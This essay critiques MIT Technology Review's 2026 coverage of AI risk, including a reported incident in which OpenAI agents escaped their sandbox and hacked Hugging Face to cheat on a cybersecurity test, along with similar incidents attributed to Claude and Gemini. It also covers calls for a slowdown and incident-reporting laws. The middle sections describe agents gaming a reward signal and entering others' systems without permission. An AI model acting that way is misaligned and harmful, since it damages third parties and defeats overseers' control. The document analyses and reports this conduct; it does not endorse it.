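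Both camps from the State of AI edition have since updated their views. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid change, shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani that month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call AI transformative and expect fast progress. They still think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The conspiracy-theory line doesn't reflect this ongoing disagreement between informed people.

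### The magazine's reasons, and a critic's objection

Mat Honan explained MIT Technology Review's approach in the same January/February issue. He wrote that technology can be both a powerful force for good and "an enormous factory for hype, bullshit, and harmful ideas." The staff try to keep both in mind and approach their subjects with "curious skepticism." Honan said it is easy to be cynical about the industry, partly because so many startups in the 2010s promised to change the world and delivered little more than convenience.

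*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) is the most direct challenge to this kind of journalism, though Green also opposes hype. Green criticizes the common view that hype is a problem because it is inaccurate and that the remedy is a better-informed public. He argues that hype is harmful because it helps the AI industry gather money and power, spread its products and escape democratic control. If so, the right response would be to challenge the companies' legitimacy and organize against them.

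Green's abstract doesn't name the magazine, but the objection applies to much of Hype Correction, which aimed to show what AI can and can't do. It applies less to the stories on Altman and the bubble, which were about influence and money. The argument still holds after the mathematical results of 2026, because a company can use a true claim to gain power as easily as a false one. But people deciding how to respond to AI still need to know which claims are true, including whether a company's proof is correct, and they can't learn that by contesting the company's power.

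## AI risk and policy: the 2026 incidents, the calls to slow down and the law

In late 2025, the magazine's coverage included two arguments about AI risk, both based on skepticism about AI companies. If the companies exaggerate what their systems can do, predictions of catastrophe may be overblown too. But if they also exaggerate how well they understand those systems, the warnings become more plausible. Will Douglas Heaven relied heavily on the second argument in his essays after the attacks of 2026.

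### The doomers' reply, December 2025

Hype Correction included one story about people who worry that AI will work too well, "The AI doomers feel undeterred," by freelance journalist Garrison Lovely. Lovely called this "a weird time to be an AI doomer" in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post that reproduces the story's opening. Lovely's interviewees included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

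Lovely described a small but influential community that thinks AI could become so capable that it threatens humanity's existence. Its members argue that, without more regulation, the industry could build systems it can't control. They commonly expect such systems to follow AGI.

Much of the package seemed to undercut the doomers. Heaven had written in the opening essay that LLMs are not the doorway to AGI, and if that is right, the most obvious route to catastrophe is closed for now. The doomers could reasonably answer that a disappointing product launch is evidence about when dangerous systems might arrive, but little evidence about whether anyone could control them. Someone who moves their forecast for AGI from five years to fifteen has less reason to panic but still has reason to want rules and research, since both take years.

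Lovely pointed out that many of these people prefer to be called advocates for AI safety. The headline used the word "doomers", which makes a policy position sound like a gloomy temperament. The magazine's own view was unclear from its short items. A month before reporting the views of people who fear AGI, it had published a social media post comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory.

### The Hugging Face attack in The Download

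In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed a slowdown in AI development.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported that observers saw the incident as the first real-world case of a loss of control. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth noted that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

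The Download led an edition with Heaven's response, an essay from The Algorithm. The website version, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented. But we’ve been here before* (2026), is dated July 27. Charlotte Jee, who had written the newsletter years earlier, had the byline for this edition.

In the introduction, Heaven described feeling "genuine chills" for the first time about what language models can do after reading OpenAI's account. But Heaven called the attack "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI," and said it showed that the people building and testing the technology "do not fully understand what they're doing." Heaven also mentioned having pushed back against AI scare stories for years, which makes this alarm stronger evidence than alarm from someone who is always alarmed.

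The edition gave readers only this interpretation. Several of its ten must-reads were about AI, but none followed up on the attack. The introduction also said "we've been here before" without naming the precedent, so readers had to click through to find out what Heaven was comparing the attack with.

The third must-read in an August edition reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Silicon Valley to pause AI development. The line underneath said that House Democrats were pressing AI leaders "over rogue models," a description Heaven had rejected a few weeks earlier. The line summarized a Washington Post story, so the newsletter's own view had not necessarily changed. But readers of both editions got two incompatible accounts of what had gone wrong, with no reference in either edition to the other.

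MIT Technology Review also took the August edition's quote of the day from Sanders, which included the plea to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." The last link under the must-read led to the magazine's own story about a populist backlash against AI. This encouraged readers to see the call for a pause as part of a political mood. A link to someone who studies how to control AI systems would have helped them judge whether Sanders was right.

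### "The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?"

Heaven returned to the subject in an essay on September 14. The file name of its illustration includes "AIAlgo", which suggests that Heaven wrote the essay for The Algorithm, as with the July piece. If so, The Download could have promoted it that day or the next.

Over the previous weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the industry to slow the development of LLMs. He listed dangers ranging from cyberattacks and bioterrorism to severe economic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him. According to the translation in MITテクノロジーレビュー, Heaven asked readers to consider how unlikely this agreement was. Only months before, Musk and Altman had attacked each other's reputations in court.

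The Japanese edition's introduction argues that the models behind the attack were defective rather than too clever, because their training had gone wrong. It also asks whether the leaders want to reduce the risk or to deal with crises at their own companies. The summary at the top, credited to Anthropic's model Claude, adds that a slowdown would mostly let the labs sort out their internal disorder, and that real safety would require them to be more transparent.

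The English headline is open-ended and uses the word "doomer," which the magazine had applied to the companies' critics nine months earlier. The Japanese headline calls the companies' agreement unnatural, so Japanese readers saw the suspicion before they read the argument.

Other writers reacted to the same events that day. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026) went further than Heaven about the executives' motives, arguing in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Futrelle (2026) took the opposite view in The Nation, advising readers in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Heaven's position was between these two, taking the attack seriously but not taking the executives at their word.

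### Badly trained or too clever?

Heaven's view that training was at fault has some support. Willison (2026) pointed out on Hacker News that OpenAI's timeline lists the start of a training run for an experimental, unreleased model on May 7. OpenAI also mentioned a "reward signal," the score used in training to rate how well a model is doing. Willison guessed from this that the model was still being trained when it misbehaved. If so, its behavior is weaker evidence about the products people use than a finished model's would be.

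But the model also had to be good at hacking. Barry wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, for the research group Epoch AI, that the group had already expected leading models to be able to carry out such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks. A less capable model with the same training would probably have failed to get in.

Bad training and high capability can make each other worse. Suppose a training exercise awards a point for solving a problem, but a model can also get the point by working out how to exploit the scoring. In 100 attempts, a weak model solves the problem 20 times and exploits the scoring once, so about 5% of its points come from the exploit. A stronger model solves the problem 40 times and exploits the scoring 40 times, so half of its points do. Training reinforces whatever earned the points, so the stronger model learns far more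 bad behavior from the same flaw.

This is close to what many of the doomers have long worried about. Their worry requires only that a model be very capable and pursue something its developers didn't intend, not that it be malicious or have escaped its training. Calling a model "badly trained" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, especially if its developers can't tell that the training has gone wrong until another company calls the police.

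According to *Media Monitor*, the magazine reported in a September story that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the cybersecurity test. That motive fits Heaven's account of a training failure better than a story about machines that wanted to be free. But the agents had to escape their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and get into another company's systems, which is some evidence against the idea that the models weren't clever.

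In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued in October that the agents were not really "cheating" or "hacking," but had followed a logical path to an outside server after OpenAI failed to restrict them properly. Higgins blamed the panic on writers who accept whatever the industry says about the power of its products. Higgins may have a point about "cheating," since training teaches a model to pursue whatever earns it a reward, but "hacking" seems fair, since the agents entered another company's systems without permission. The criticism of writers doesn't fit Heaven's July item well, because Heaven disputed OpenAI's claim that the attack was unprecedented and put the blame on people.

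Even a full account of one attack couldn't show what better-trained models would do or whether Amodei and the others were sincere.

### Why would rivals ask to be slowed down?

Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI research, was more alarmed than Heaven. He used the line "After the warning shots come the pleas" to introduce a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI labs, including chief scientists and cofounders. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier of automated AI development.

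Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, so he was writing about a plea from his own colleagues and competitors. Readers have reason to be careful, but it is unclear which way they should adjust, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers or cost them a great deal of money.

The agreement between rivals may be less strange than Heaven suggested. A few days before Heaven's essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the leaders' dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone risks falling behind and one that presses ahead risks losing control. If every company would prefer that they all slowed down but none wants to go first, even bitter enemies have reason to ask a government to make them do it together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the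 stakes.

That argument explains why companies might not slow down on their own, but not why they would keep quiet about their failures. A company can publish an honest account of an accident without waiting for its rivals. Heaven's case for transparency is strong on this point, and the magazine's later reporting strengthened it. According to *Media Monitor*, the magazine reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers had uncovered it.

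Other developers had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude had hacked into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that Gemini had been caught hacking other companies. Similar failures at three leading developers suggest that the industry's training and testing methods are at fault, rather than bad luck with a single model. That supports Heaven's July verdict better than the narrower September claim about defective models.

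### The gaps in the law

The magazine's late-September story was about what the companies had been legally required to reveal. It mostly explained the rules, which matter more than any of the executives' statements. By then California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

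The reporting rules apply only to "critical safety incidents," according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the story. These are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack seems to have fallen far short of the first two thresholds. Whether it met the third is more arguable, but the magazine concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents.

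The magazine's use of the word "gaps" makes its judgment clear. It argued that smaller attacks can be precursors of dangerous ones and that the laws don't account for this. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told the magazine that the incidents show the law isn't ready. The summary includes nobody who defends the thresholds, though there is a case for them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that puts recent incidents of misaligned behavior in the tens of thousands. A state office that received a full report on each would struggle to find the ones that mattered. Requiring reports only when an agent enters someone else's systems would be a reasonable compromise, and it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

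Without such a duty, governments have to use investigative powers from other laws or go to court. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that US law covers agents that act on their own.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, described a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its application is unclear partly because it was written for people who knowingly break into computers. An AI agent is not a person, and its developer can say the attack was unintended. Johnson found no clear answer under existing law, and lawmakers and experts are also considering consumer protection rules and new legislation.

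A lawsuit also needs a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face, the obvious candidate, chose not to sue, according to the magazine. By late October, however, Dempsey was describing so many AI lawsuits and investigations that they were hard to keep track of. Anyone suing over the attack could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, citing Barry's point that experts already expected models to have this ability. A lawsuit could also force OpenAI to disclose details that no reporting law has required it to publish.

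Congress may eventually settle the question of blame. Stanciuc reported that it was drafting bills in October, but until one becomes law, courts will have to apply statutes that weren't written with AI agents in mind.

### Present harms

Judged by the number of stories, the two summer editions do not fit Lennard's complaint that talk of doom crowds out existing harms, though two editions are a small sample. The July must-reads included users' chats with Claude that anyone could read online, Spotify's problem with low-quality AI music, and privacy trouble with Meta's smart glasses. The August edition covered new Chinese rules for emotionally interactive AI, a backlash against surveillance cameras that track cars, and an 82-year-old who turned down $26 million rather than let a data center replace her farm. The top item in July was about loss of control, as were one must-read and the quote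 of the day in August.

Heaven had space to interpret the Hugging Face attack and give a personal view of it, while the present harms got a headline and a line or two each, often with a joke. The July edition included the nickname "pervert glasses" for Meta's glasses. The August headline on the Chinese rules was "China is breaking up AI relationships," which makes the government sound paternalistic. The related link, to a magazine story on how easily people fall for chatbots, gives a better idea of why a government might step in.

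Humor suits a newsletter that people read over breakfast, and some of these harms are fairly minor. But a short, funny item rarely includes how many people a problem affects or how badly. Readers could conclude that losing control of AI is a serious question and that dependence on a chatbot is mostly a curiosity, even though chatbot dependence is already affecting people.

The Hugging Face attack falls on both sides of Lennard's divide. It harmed a real company, which went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and it is some of the best available evidence about whether developers can control more powerful systems. Stronger reporting duties and clearer liability would help with both concerns, whether or not the executives asking for a slowdown are sincere.
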